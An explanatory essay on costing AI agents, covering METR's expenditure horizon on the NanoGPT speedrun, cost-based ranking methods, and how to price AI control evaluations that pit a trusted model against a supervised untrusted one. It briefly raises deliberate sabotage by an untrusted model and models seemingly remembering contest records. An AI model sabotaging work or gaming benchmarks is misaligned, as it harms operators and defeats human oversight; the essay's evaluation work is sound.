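In July 2026 METR proposed the expenditure horizon, a measure that does not require a price for success because it uses the cost of human work as the basis for comparison. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget above which people, rather than the agent, would make more progress with the same money.

Finding the horizon requires two curves, one showing the agent's progress against spending and the other showing people's. The curves cross because agents tend to progress quickly at first and then stall. According to METR, they stall because they can find only certain kinds of improvement, so a second $1,000 may bring little further progress even if the agent outperformed a person on the first $1,000.

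METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on fixed hardware. Contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two prolific contributors, who reported about 142 hours of work on six records that together made training 9.8 percent faster. An AI model also estimated the hours behind every record, and METR multiplied its estimates by 1.58 to match the contributors' reports. This gave about 16 hours of work per 1 percent speedup, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

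Six AI models then worked alone, starting from a record of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026. Each could spend up to $10,000 on model calls and computing. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR reran their solutions, so their horizons were $0. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best two were Opus 4.8, which made training about 1.5 percent faster, and GPT-5.5, which made it about 1 percent faster.

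The contest's maintainer judged about 70 percent of these two models' contributions fit to merge. The mergeable contributions accounted for roughly 60 percent of the speedup for Opus 4.8 and 50 percent for GPT-5.5. The maintainer praised GPT-5.5's overhaul of how the program loads data, but called most of the changes "fiddling with knobs" and rejected some as brittle. The published horizons include the rejected work, so they overstate what the project would have gained.

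The horizon is also sensitive to the estimated cost of human progress.

| Assumed human cost of a 1 percent speedup | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Lowering the human cost from $2,500 to $1,000 shortens Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 27 and puts GPT-5.5 ahead. The true cost may well be higher than $2,500, which would lengthen the horizons. The estimate excludes around 500 hours of background thinking and discussion that one contributor reported, as well as the published research that some records built on.

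METR acknowledges other limits. The trial doesn't measure people and agents working together, which is how most research with AI happens. A developer may have trained its model on the contest, and in METR's earlier trials from an older starting point, some models seemed to remember later records. The horizon has no finite value once an agent beats people at every budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* adds that METR didn't test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, so the dollar figures were already dated when they appeared.

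METR also defines a cost saving, which is the largest difference between what people would have charged for the agent's progress and what the agent spent. If an agent spent $500 on a 1 percent speedup that people would have charged $2,500 for, it would save $2,000. A long horizon doesn't necessarily mean a large saving, because at the horizon the agent and people cost the same. METR considers the saving somewhat closer to the agent's economic value than the horizon is, but harder to explain and estimate.

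### Supervised against trusted at equal cost

In a control evaluation, the trusted model could take the place of people. The curves would then probably cross the other way, because the trusted model is cheap and should solve more tasks than the supervised system at small budgets. The useful figure would be the budget above which the supervised system solves more.

Control evaluations usually report only one point on each curve. In the running example, the trusted model solves 30 percent of tasks at 10 cents each, and the supervised system solves 62 percent at $2.60 each, including a minute of review. Nobody has measured what share the trusted model would solve at $2.60 per task, which would pay for 26 attempts. As in the earlier software repair example, the extra attempts might be enough for it to match the supervised system.

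An evaluator would therefore need to run both systems on the same tasks at a range of budgets, up to the most the operator would pay. METR recommends counting all costs, such as experiments. For a supervised system, that includes extra review, so where the two curves cross depends on the reviewers' wages. METR also notes that giving every task the same budget produces a different curve from giving hard tasks more, so both systems need the same rule for allocating budget. Finally, someone has to check that the solutions are usable, as the maintainer did for NanoGPT.

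Even then, the crossing may be hard to locate. If the two curves rise at similar rates, a small error in either curve moves the crossing a long way, much as a small gap between T and N makes U unstable.

### Why decisions need a ranking

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, argue for a single figure. Researchers often plot success against cost and mark the Pareto frontier, the systems that no other system beats on both. This eliminates bad choices but can't rank a cheap, error-prone model against an expensive, accurate one. Zellinger and Thomson instead ask the operator to set a price per mistake, per minute of waiting and per question the system declines to answer, then add these charges to the cost of inference.

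Zellinger and Thomson tested six models on 500 hard mathematics problems. The models trained to reason step by step made far fewer mistakes but cost 10 to 100 times as much per question. If waiting costs nothing, the reasoning models are the better choice once a mistake costs more than a threshold, which the paper gives as 1 cent in one place and 20 cents in another. Both figures are tiny compared with the cost of most human work, so Zellinger and Thomson advise operators to use the most powerful model available instead of trying to save money on inference.

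Combining all costs into one figure can also prevent false economies. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) points out that a cheaper run can raise total spending if people have to redo more of the work.

One objection is that operators rarely know the prices. For medical diagnosis, Zellinger and Thomson put the price of an error at about $1,000, but their calculation from malpractice payouts gives $333. Health economists also disagree about how much to pay for an extra year of life in good health. Eckermann calculates from 2013 evidence that Britain's health service should have paid at most £1,729. The services that new treatments actually displaced cost £12,713 for each such year. A treatment that costs £5,000 per year gained would be acceptable by the second figure but too expensive by the first.

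A rough price is often enough. Zellinger and Thomson recommend repeating the calculation over a range of prices, and report that the best model often stays the same over much of that range. *Methods for analyzing cost effectiveness data from cluster randomized trials* describes the same practice in medicine, and *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) recommends it for the assumed value of an AI agent's tasks. In the running example, the supervised system with one minute of review beats the trusted model whenever a success is worth more than $7.81, so an operator who thinks a success is worth between $20 and $200 doesn't need a better estimate to choose between them.

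### Prices that differ between operators

The argument for separate figures is that prices change and differ between operators. Kapoor and Stroebl's team pointed out in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) that companies charge different amounts for the same model and that a price can change overnight. On its 2025 leaderboard, the team noted that the price of OpenAI's o3 had fallen by 80 percent since its release. Such a cut in the cost of the untrusted model and its safety measures would raise the running example's net value score from 0.55 to 0.76 without any extra review, even though no test result would change.

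A technical fault can distort costs just as much. One agent in *AutoDataBench* spent $746.55 because a cache, which makes repeated input cheaper, never switched on. The researchers estimated that it would otherwise have spent $168.20. A reader who saw only a net value couldn't correct for the fault.

A sum can also hide which cost dominates. Suppose a second supervised system solves only 52 percent of the tasks, at the same $1.60 per attempt, but needs no extra review. At $10 per success, its net value is $3.60 per task, the same as for the system that solves 62 percent and needs one minute of review. If reviewers cost $120 an hour instead of $60, the second system is better by a dollar per task. If reviewers still cost $60 but a success is worth $20, the first is better by a dollar. An operator who can't hire reviewers can use only the second system, which isn't apparent from the equal totals.

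Separate figures also have a weakness, because the decision-maker still has to weigh them and may do so inconsistently. *The status of health economic evaluation within decision making in Austria* (Zechmeister-Koss, Stanak and Wolf, 2019) discusses studies that list costs and health effects side by side. These are more transparent, but they make treatments harder to compare and let readers pick whichever figures suit them. Countries that adopted an explicit rule based on cost per unit of health ended up with a more even spread of expensive treatments between regions. But officials make little use of economic studies partly because many report only final totals.

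Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, take an intermediate approach. The operator sets a reliability target, and the evaluator finds the cheapest mix of AI work and human review that meets it, then checks the result on new cases. The evaluator reports reliability, review and cost separately. This avoids assigning a monetary value to success, but setting the target requires a similar judgment, such as whether going from 76 to 80 percent reliability is worth the extra reviews. The cheapest mix can also depend on local wages.

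Evaluators can accommodate both approaches by publishing the raw quantities and letting operators add them up. Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing token counts beside dollar costs so that readers can apply current prices, and *AgenticVBench* (2026), a test of video editing, reports both. For a control evaluation, evaluators would also need to publish the three success rates and the minutes of review.

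### Risk and net value

*A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) proposes a fuller sum for companies that also subtracts the expected loss from an agent's wrong actions. It suggests that in finance this loss and the cost of oversight often outweigh all the other terms. For an untrusted model, the expected loss would have to include deliberate sabotage, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely that is.

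Without this term, removing safety measures that cost money and don't improve the work always raises net value. In the running example with one minute of review, the safety measures reduce net value by $2.40 per task, or $24,000 over 10,000 tasks. An operator who fears a $10 million loss would break even if the measures lowered the probability of that loss over those tasks by 0.24 percentage points.
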